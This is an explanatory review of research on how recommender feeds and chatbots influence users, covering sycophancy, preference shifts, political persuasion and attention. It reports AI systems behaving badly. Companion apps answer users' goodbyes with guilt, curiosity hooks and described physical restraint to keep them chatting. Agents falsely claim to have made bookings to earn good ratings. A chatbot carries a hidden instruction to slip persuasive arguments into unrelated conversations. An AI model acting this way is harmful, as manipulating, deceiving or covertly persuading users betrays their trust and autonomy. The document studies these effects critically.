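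Anthropic, which makes Claude, measured sycophancy in real conversations where people asked for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company's own automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a relationship dispute, the chatbot is usually given only one side of the story and has no agreed answer to check against. The figures cover only requests for guidance, so the rate may differ in other conversations.

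Which model ranks as the most sycophantic can depend on the test. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. It was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which scores advice on personal problems. A chatbot could therefore do well on one of these tests and still flatter people in other ways.

### When users say goodbye

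Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, so they can exploit the social awkwardness of ending a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps and classified them by hand.

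| App | Manipulative replies | Showed adverts | Sold premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the user feel guilty, hinted at a secret or a selfie still to come, or described grabbing the user's arm. The audit recorded the replies but can't show whether designers asked for them, training on engagement produced them, or the companion was playing a dramatic character.

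To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

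| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity: one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure: demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Guilt: the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting for longer, but greater enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Curiosity worked best, keeping people for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after an ordinary farewell. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters, the user said again that they were leaving. Many users stayed polite, even after a message in which the companion "grabbed" them.

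Guilt, pressure and restraint made people more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it, but the curiosity hook had neither effect. De Freitas told Karpas in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. That slightly overstates his own findings, because participants did rate the hook as more manipulative than a plain farewell, though they didn't hold it against the app. Companies that watch for complaints and cancellations would therefore have reason to drop guilt and keep the curiosity hook.

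The experiment covers one goodbye to an unfamiliar companion. The few extra messages people sent don't show that they would return more often, or that someone who has talked to the same companion for a year would react the same way. Goodbyes are also fairly uncommon. They appeared in 12 to 23% of the conversations in three other datasets that De Freitas and colleagues examined, though more often in long conversations.

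### New features and the incentive to use them

Newer features such as memory, which carries details from one conversation into the next, give chatbots more occasions to influence people. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could also supply the cues a chatbot needs to target people. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a chatbot that couldn't see users' goals lowered its standard for everyone, but a real chatbot with months of saved conversations may be able to infer which users want reassurance.

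A voice can make a chatbot seem more like a person. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people disclosed more to humanlike systems, trusted them more and were more likely to comply with their requests. A chatbot that sends unprompted messages can also reach people who had not planned to open the app.

Agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse also act on a user's behalf, often out of sight. The failed bookings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues show why this could be a problem. If people rate an agent before they can check its work, a convincing false claim that it made a booking earns the same thumbs-up as a real booking.

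How a company earns money affects which of these opportunities it has reason to use. A company that sells adverts gains from longer conversations because they have room for more adverts. With a flat monthly subscription, each extra message uses computing power that the company has to pay for and brings in no extra money. Someone who gets help in five minutes and renews every month is therefore more profitable than someone who chats all night for the same fee. But the company still needs people to renew, so it gains from their attachment to the chatbot as well as from its usefulness. If it also sells extras inside the app, it has another reason to keep people there, where they may buy more.

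The farewell audit doesn't show a simple link between adverts and manipulation. The two apps with the highest rates of manipulation carried adverts, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five that used manipulative tactics. Flourish, the only app that used none of these tactics, is a wellness service run as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. One app is too few to show that its legal form or business model made the difference.

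Makers of general chatbots also track whether people come back. Meta chose hearts as a training signal partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. Han and colleagues suggest training directly on retention and engagement in future. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, though it also looked at whether they returned. That policy removes a reason to prolong a conversation, but counting return visits doesn't distinguish people who came back for useful help from those who came back for flattery.

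## Whether small influences add up

Whether the small influences of feeds and chatbots add up depends on how strong each one is, how often it occurs and how quickly it fades.

### How a system can gain by changing its users

A user's preferences change over time, partly in response to what a system shows them. When a system changes what its users want, researchers call the change a preference shift. Engineers usually treat preferences as fixed and build systems to find them.

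*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that engineers score on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score can rise because the recommender gets better at predicting or because its audience becomes easier to predict. A news site that recommends inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away or strengthen its existing readers' taste for such stories. Either change raises accuracy, and engineers can't tell from the score alone whether the recommender improved or its audience changed.

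Training won't necessarily lead a recommender to improve its score this way. If engineers train it only on the immediate response to each item, nothing in the training connects today's recommendation with what the user clicks on next month. X's formula, which scores each post by the predicted reactions to it, appears to work like this. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" in such cases and show that changing the training method can lead a program to act on it. They added a second layer of training, which runs several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best.

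In one of their tests, a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so zero was the right guess for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other less variable, which made later rounds easier. Ordinary training produced programs that guessed zero. With the second layer, many programs made the wrong guess that made later rounds easier.

The second layer had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, where users' interests drifted sooner, faster and further. The researchers had built drift into the simulation, so this doesn't show that real readers change. But it suggests that if a company tests versions of a feed for weeks and keeps whichever brings people back most often, it could end up choosing a version that changes its users, even though each version predicts only the next click.

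*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a recommender that maximises engagement over a long period gains by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Some preferences may be easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. In the paper's simulation, such a recommender drove users with varied tastes towards the same tastes, and one that considered only the next choice did so to a lesser degree. Ordinary engagement figures would not reveal the problem, since a user whose tastes had changed completely would still count as engaged. The paper also says that nobody had yet measured the extent of unwanted influence in practice.

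*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he rates each later one at +100. His running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, whereas showing him nothing scores zero throughout. A system rewarded for only one step therefore does best by showing Bob nothing, but if it is rewarded for the total over three or more steps, it does best by converting him.

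The same paper proves a more general result for cases where the system can cause one irreversible change in a person's preferences. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then causing the change is the best strategy over a long enough period, because the system gives up reward only at the start and gains at every later step.

Designing a system to look only a short way ahead does not solve the problem. A system that considers one step at a time will always choose clickbait, because clickbait gets a click now and erodes the user's trust later. A system that looks further ahead may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

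It is also hard to judge whether a change was bad. Before his conversion, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, but afterwards he wants it always to show them. A user satisfaction survey would count the converted Bob as a success, so the preferences users report after months of use may partly reflect the system's influence.

### A toy case

Suppose a preference is a number between 0 and 1, such as the strength of someone's taste for true-crime videos. It starts at 0.2, and each day the feed moves it 5% of the remaining way towards 1:

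preference after t days = 1 − 0.8 × 0.95^t

The first day moves it only to 0.24, but after 30 days it has reached about 0.83.

Now suppose that friends, work and other interests pull the preference back toward 0.2 each day, closing 5% of the gap. It then settles at 0.6, where the daily push and pull are both 0.02 and cancel out. If the pull continues every day but the push occurs only one day in thirty, the preference barely moves.

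| Days | Daily push, no pull back | Daily push, equal pull back | Push one day in 30, daily pull back (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 90 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

Each push is equally strong in all three columns, so a one-day experiment could not distinguish the first two. After the feed stops, the new taste is permanent unless there is a pull back, in which case about half of the remaining change disappears every two weeks.

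The 5% figure is invented, and real influences may not be so regular. Researchers have to expose people to an influence repeatedly and keep measuring its effect to find out which column is closest to real life.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could do this more subtly through covert persuasion, in which a chatbot inserts arguments into conversations about other topics without telling the user. Overt persuasion is a conversation openly meant to change someone's mind.

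*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared the two in a field experiment. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After about four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. Another 1,106 had the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 did too, but also had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

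When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or similar subjects, the hidden instruction required the chatbot to add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only if they fit naturally. The researchers chose basic income because it is related to many everyday questions and few Americans have firm views on it.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
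|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the basic-income material, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect barely passed the one-sided statistical test the researchers had registered in advance. The difference of one percentage point in support was too small to distinguish from zero.

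One reason for the small effect is that the topic seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of that group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, only 60% of the group ever met the topic. If the chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, the effect per person reached was:

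0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Velez and colleagues estimate the effect on people who received the covert arguments at 0.068 SD. Their stricter definition of being reached requires the chatbot to have argued its assigned side, and the hidden instruction raised the share of people who met it by only 51 percentage points. On either calculation, the effect was less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. A passing remark about basic income in an answer about household budgets evidently persuades much less than a discussion of the policy itself.

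The experiment found no sign that the effect built up over time. In seven weekly surveys, the estimates stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend. Each had a margin of error of roughly 0.035 SD, so the surveys could have missed a slow rise to the final 0.034 SD but would have detected a rise to anything near 0.36 SD.

People whose earlier conversations offered more openings also received more covert arguments, but their views shifted no more than other participants' views. The third of participants with the most openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. We can learn little about heavy exposure from a difference of roughly one conversation versus two.

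Some evidence suggests that the arguments worked briefly and then wore off. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week, and 0.034 SD among everyone. Velez and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the results, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. Still, the pattern resembles the third column of the toy case, where each push has mostly faded before the next one comes.

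Covert persuasion also had a downside for the chatbot's owner. The covert group was more likely than the control group to feel that the platform was biased or trying to persuade them, by 0.12 to 0.13 SD. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD, although they sent about as many messages as the others during the study. More forceful arguments would probably persuade more people but also lead more of them to notice the persuasion.

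The design's limitations don't all bias the result in the same direction. Basic income is a single issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so the effect on a subject such as abortion would probably be smaller. There would also be fewer opportunities to influence opinion, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. The researchers also paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which created more opportunities than many users would on their own.

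However, participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive information, which could have made them more sceptical. The chatbot was also instructed to be restrained, and a company could train a model to persuade rather than just instruct it to. Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using one assistant, and much of the exposure came in the last three weeks. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see whether the effect lasted, but dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

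Even a small average effect could matter in politics. If a company could move one voter in a hundred across millions of users without anyone finding out, it would decide a close election. Velez and colleagues think outside auditors could detect such an attempt, because the arguments would have to appear in the chatbot's replies.

### How long a changed opinion lasts

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a shorter test on the same platform and found that the chatbot's effect on opinions faded over several weeks. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which told some of them that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 SD. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and about nine weeks after the test ended it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

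The effect therefore shrank by about 40% in three weeks. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, about 0.04 SD would have remained after nine weeks, close to what the researchers measured.

At that rate, half the effect of a conversation remains after about four weeks, so repeated conversations can build on one another. If someone had a similar conversation every four weeks, each would add 0.168 SD to the remaining half of the previous total, and the total just after each conversation would approach 0.34 SD. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which the test didn't examine. People who have already heard the arguments may well change their views less.

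Other experiments also find that overt persuasion by AI is strong at first and then mostly fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations, mostly about UK policies, with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change after a neutral chat.

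The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching that let them study the AI that had beaten them.

The AI's main advantage was how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

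These findings are compatible with the weak effect of covert persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation about a policy. The covert chatbot had only a sentence or two in which to persuade its users, in conversations they had started for other reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues say that long conversations are hard to reproduce outside paid surveys, and that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

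They contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In a separate test, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

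*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is a larger, earlier study in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Taken together, the two studies suggest that the change in opinion fades more slowly as time passes. If people lost 60% of the remaining change every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found 14% left, with the typical participant followed up after ten months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but the results don't fit a constant rate of fading. Most of the change seems to disappear within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. Repeated conversations could in principle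 add to that lasting part, though neither study repeated them over months.

The 2025 study found little support, within a single conversation, for the common fear that influence also grows as a system learns more about its user. The researchers gave models the user's initial opinion and reasons for it, or trained them on such information together with details such as age, gender and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. However, a questionnaire is a poor substitute for the months of saved conversations that a chatbot with memory can use, and the study didn't test whether familiarity makes people trust a chatbot more.

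### Accounts that people keep following

An influence can also last by changing what a person sees later. For example, users who follow an account they found through X's recommendations continue to see its posts.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this, run on X in the summer of 2023. About three quarters of the 4,965 US users who completed it had previously been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers paid each person to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks.

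Switching the algorithm on shifted people's opinions about policies and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither change affected people's party loyalties, their hostility towards the other party or their life satisfaction.

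The accounts that people followed showed the same asymmetry. Users who switched to the algorithm became 0.18 SD more likely to follow conservative political activists, but switching the algorithm off didn't make people unfollow them. Because of the accounts they had added, people who had switched to the algorithm also had a larger share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds. The share was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than for people who had never switched.

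In the toy case, following an account raises the level to which a preference returns. If that level rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the preference settles at 0.65 while the feed is pushing it. After the feed stops, the preference falls to 0.3 rather than returning to 0.2.

This could explain why earlier studies found no political effect from switching off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram. The users in those studies had already been exposed to the algorithms and may already have been following the accounts that influenced their political views. A trial that removes an algorithm for a few weeks could therefore miss most of the effect it had in previous years.

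But the evidence that the effect persists is indirect. The researchers inferred persistence from two different groups of people. They didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, although Nature Asia's account of the study describes the shift in opinion as lasting after people returned to a chronological feed. Users who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may be unusual, for example in wanting more control over what they see, so they might react more strongly to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The findings also come from one platform in one summer.

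### Habits and tastes

Most of this evidence concerns political opinions, which are hard for small influences to change. Covert persuasion also had to wait for a natural opening, so people in the covert group encountered basic income in about two conversations in eight weeks. Feeds and sycophantic chatbots don't have this limit. A feed that favours one kind of video can show dozens in an evening, and a sycophantic chatbot can agree with its user in every reply. Their influence is closer to the daily push in the first two columns of the toy case than to the occasional push in the third.

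However, people can get bored of a nudge they see often, and its effect then weakens. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (Qing He and colleagues, 2026) studied this using videos in which AI placed the participant's face on the body of a fitter person doing wall-sits and crunches. Every day for 28 days, participants watched their own video before doing each exercise to exhaustion, while a comparison group exercised without the videos.

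In the last week, the people with videos had improved since their first day by about 31 percentage points more than the comparison group on wall-sits and 28 points more on crunches. But they gained most of this lead early. Their improvement slowed after about two weeks, and by the final week both groups were improving at a similar rate. Their interest in the exercises also rose sharply in the first week, then fell towards the comparison group's level. One participant blamed the loss of interest on the videos being repetitive.

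The nudge thus stopped improving people's performance, but they kept the gains they had already made. He and colleagues suggest that participants adopted the fitter version of themselves as their own standard, so they no longer needed the video to motivate them. This evidence is tentative. Of the 31 people who began the study, 15 finished, and because the videos continued throughout, it can't show whether the benefit would have lasted without them. Participants were also trying to get fitter, and a nudge towards something people already want may last longer than one they would reject. A feed can also avoid some of the boredom, because it has new videos every day and can switch to another subject when interest drops.

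Asking chatbots for advice is one habit that could build up over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some models drew on earlier conversations, others drew on a survey that participants had filled in beforehand, and the rest had no personal information. People with personalised models came to differ from the others in their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. Personalisation may therefore affect how people use a chatbot even when it adds little to a single political argument. Five days is too short to tell whether such changes keep growing or level off as the fitness gains did.

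## Effects on time spent and the ability to concentrate

Time spent is easier to study than the ability to concentrate, because phones and servers record it. To find out how much of that time is due to the feed's ranking, researchers have to change the ranking and keep the rest of the app the same. Outsiders can rarely do that, so several of the best figures come from trials that companies ran or helped to run.

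### Replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones

In the months around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, while others kept the ranked one. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on both apps. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) gives the figures, along with those from other tests of chronological or partly chronological feeds:

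| Service | Length of test | Change compared with the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | About 10 days | 3% less time, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Several years | About 38% fewer posts shown per day |

Twitter's figure counts posts, not minutes, and people may spend longer on each post when they see fewer. The 2018 test suggests that short trials can miss part of the effect, since use was still dropping when Facebook stopped it.

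Some of the time went to other apps. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the outside researchers on the 2020 project, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that Facebook users with the chronological feed used Instagram more, while Instagram users turned to TikTok. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports increases of 36% for TikTok and 20% for YouTube. Over the whole study, users spent an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 on YouTube, or about five minutes a day combined. Ranking therefore adds less to total screen time than to time on any one app.

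Taken at face value, the trial suggests that ranking accounted for about a fifth of the time people spent on Facebook and a tenth of the time they spent on Instagram. The long-run share could be higher, because participants' friends still had ranked feeds and the algorithm therefore still influenced which posts reached participants. People who had used a ranked feed for years may also have kept opening the app out of habit.

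People would not be glad to save all of the time they lose on a chronological feed. The feed can bury a close friend's news under posts from a busy page, and someone who leaves early for that reason misses something useful. According to Iyer, the chronological feed on Facebook also had mixed effects on quality, cutting uncivil content by almost half but raising the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds.

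### Two months of improvements at Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a subtler change than removing ranking altogether. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix, where all the researchers worked, froze its recommender for one group of subscribers and gave another group every improvement its engineers released. The experiment covered 8.56 million subscribers, enough to detect tiny differences.

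The updated recommender raised viewing time by 0.37%, or about 13 seconds per hour watched. The number of days on which people watched anything rose by 0.21%. These gains held steady or grew over the 60 days.

People watched more because the recommender became better at finding titles they would like beyond the biggest hits. When a recommender has little data on who would like a title, it tends to recommend popular ones instead. The improvements moved recommendations away from the most-watched 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones. Subscribers gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings in total, but the average title they played was about as good a match as before. These measures don't suggest that the extra viewing was of poor quality, though a thumbs-up doesn't show whether someone would rather have spent the time on something else, such as sleep.

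About 80% of viewing on Netflix starts from a recommendation, but recommendations seem to cause a much smaller share of viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues (2026), cited by Aridor and colleagues, used a statistical model to estimate that the number of days with any viewing would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to its main algorithm of ten years ago. Most people who didn't see a good suggestion would evidently search for something or settle for another title.

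The older algorithm was also personalised, so the 4% does not capture the full effect of personalisation. It is also lower than the experiment would suggest, since a gain of 0.21% every two months would add up to about 13% over ten years. The two months in the experiment may have brought unusually large gains, new improvements may partly replace old ones, or the model's estimate may be too low.

Results from Netflix may also not apply well to TikTok. A Netflix viewer picks a film and may not need another suggestion for two hours. The video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) shows its average user roughly 400 videos a day, so its algorithm has far more chances to keep that person watching or to lose them.

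### Switching off personalisation on short-video apps

When a short-video app lets users turn personalisation off, researchers can test its effects without the company's help. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), a University of Amsterdam study, followed 88 TikTok users through one week with their normal feed and a second week with a less personalised one. Screenshots showed that in the second week participants opened the app less often and spent less time on it. They reported better control over their use but enjoyed the app less.

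Everyone had the normal week first, so a busier second week or the novelty of being watched could have caused some of the fall. In *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025) report a larger field experiment with 612 people in the EU over two weeks. Turning personalisation off reduced problematic use, a measure of trouble controlling a habit rather than of time spent. Participants also felt that the app responded less to their preferences.

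*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a longer experiment in China. Researchers paid users of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, either to do without personalisation or to stop using the app for four weeks. Afterwards, the people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin less than the control group and thought worse of it, while those who had quit went back to their usual amount. One explanation is that the first group learned from four weeks of dull videos that the app wasn't worth opening, whereas those who had quit remembered the personalised version. Another is that Douyin's recommendations no longer matched the first group's tastes and took time to improve.

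How personalisation is turned off also matters. In *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, Gao, Gao and colleagues describe a plan for a later Douyin trial in which one group logs out and watches as guests. Guests lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm's data about them, so a drop in use wouldn't be due to ranking alone.

In *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided such complications by building their own video site. Thirty students used it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. For two days, the videos suggested beside the current one came from its category, and for the other two days they came from all five categories on the site. Half the students used the two versions in the opposite order.

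The students' median watch time per session was 1,079 seconds with similar videos, 54% more than the 700 seconds with mixed ones. The rule used to select similar videos was much cruder than TikTok's. The students watched only slightly more videos per session (25 instead of 23), so most of the difference came from staying longer with each. But the study was small, the students had only 1,000 videos to choose from, and they had to use the site every day, whereas a real app competes with everything else on the phone.

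In all these experiments, personalisation kept people on short-video apps for longer, but none is a sound basis for a figure like Facebook's 20%. The effect may also change over time. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from personalisation on an education platform came mostly in a user's first weeks and then diminished, as people used up the material that suited them best. An app with an almost endless supply of new videos might not reach that limit so soon.

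Short videos can also keep people watching without personalisation. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) quotes the economist Renjie Bao's study of an American app that shows dramas in one-minute episodes. Viewers pay by topping up their accounts, and Bao used their choices from the price menu to infer how much they planned to watch. Paying users watched 82% more than they had intended, so someone who planned to watch ten episodes would typically watch about eighteen.

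Bao estimates that a temptation to keep watching lasts 11 minutes on average. Episodes are much shorter than that, so the next one renews the temptation before it fades. This temptation resembles the impulsive self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, but it comes from the episodes' length rather than a recommender's choices. In Bao's simulations, larger units, default limits and breaks each left viewers better off.

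### Two weeks without mobile internet

The best experiment on the ability to concentrate blocked all mobile internet, not just feeds. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 people who agreed to block internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group started the block immediately, and the other started two weeks later.

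The researchers measured concentration with a test in which pictures fade slowly into one another. In the usual version, participants press a key whenever they see a city and don't press it when they see a mountain, which appears about one time in ten. The task is deliberately dull, and the score reflects how reliably a person tells cities from mountains over several minutes.

Average daily screen time changed as follows:

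| Group | At the start | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked first | 314 minutes | 161 minutes | 265 minutes |
| Blocked second | 336 minutes | 322 minutes | 190 minutes |

Concentration improved in each group during its two weeks of blocking. The group still waiting to start showed no change, so practice at the test is unlikely to explain the improvement. Across both groups, Castelo and colleagues estimated an intent-to-treat effect of 0.23. They compare its size to that of ten years of age-related decline in the same ability, or a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and people with ADHD.

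The researchers calculated the 0.23 by dividing the average change by the spread of individual changes, whereas the ordinary measure divides it by the spread of scores across people. The two methods can give quite different results. For example, if people's scores before and after correlated at 0.8, the 0.23 would equal about 0.15 SD on the ordinary measure.

Only 119 people, about a quarter, kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. Their improvement was 0.26, compared with 0.23 for all participants, so people who fell short of ten days must have gained nearly as much.

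Participants may have gained from a partial block, since average screen time halved in the first group. But they also knew what the study was about and had volunteered to cut down, so they may have tried harder on the test after making the effort to do so. A third of participants didn't complete all three surveys, though dropout was similar in both groups. Those who stayed had started with better attention and mental health, so the results may not apply to the people who were struggling most.

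The trial blocked all mobile internet, so it can't isolate the effect of ranked feeds. The block also removed email, news, games and the option of checking something every few minutes. Participants slept slightly more, felt more in control of themselves, and spent more time exercising, outdoors and with other people. Any of these changes could help someone concentrate, and the block might have had the same benefit if all the feeds had been chronological. The researchers don't list attention among the gains that lasted after the block ended, so the trial is also weak evidence that phones do lasting damage to the ability to concentrate.

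### Short videos and concentration

The evidence behind fears of "TikTok brain" is mostly correlational. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis, combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. It found that people who watched more short videos tended to have poorer attention, with an average correlation of −0.38. That is substantial by the standards of psychology, but video use statistically accounts for only about 14% of the variation in attention.

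Short videos may weaken concentration, but people who struggle to concentrate may also prefer them because they require so little concentration. KU News' *Students with lower self-control tend to procrastinate with short-form video* describes research in which students with lower self-control were more likely to put off work by watching clips, which is consistent with such a preference. This habit was also associated with worse sleep and more stress, and tired, stressed students may both watch more and concentrate less. More studies of this kind would measure the correlation more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

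Many studies measure "addiction" to short videos by asking people in questionnaires whether they have trouble stopping. Someone with poor self-control will say yes and also report being easily distracted, so part of the correlation between addiction and distraction may come from measuring poor self-control twice.

Experiments have produced less alarming results, at least over weeks. In the Douyin trial, neither four weeks without personalisation nor four weeks without the app changed cognitive ability, but the group without personalisation reported working or studying more efficiently. They may have got more done because they had more free time, or expected to feel more efficient and answered accordingly. For the later Douyin trial, Gao and colleagues planned to use puzzles and the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Tests like these might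 miss a small change in how long someone can stay with a dull task, which the phone trial measured.

There is some evidence of a brief effect. Chiossi and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, interrupted 60 people during a task in which they had to remember to do something. Performance fell after a break on TikTok, but not after a break on Twitter or YouTube or a rest. Because the study compared whole apps, it can't show whether the decline was due to the videos' length, their rapid changes of subject or how well they suited the viewer. It also didn't test whether the effect lasted until the next morning.

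The evidence so far that short videos take up people's time is much stronger than the evidence that they wear down the ability to concentrate. A lapse after a ten-minute break is very different from a permanent loss of concentration. Establishing whether short videos cause a permanent loss would require trials that vary the feed for months and test attention well after the last video.

### Giving up sooner after help from a chatbot

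Chatbots don't usually interrupt a task, but they raise a different worry about concentration. They can do the task for the user, and someone who always gets an answer in seconds may lose the habit of working through a problem.
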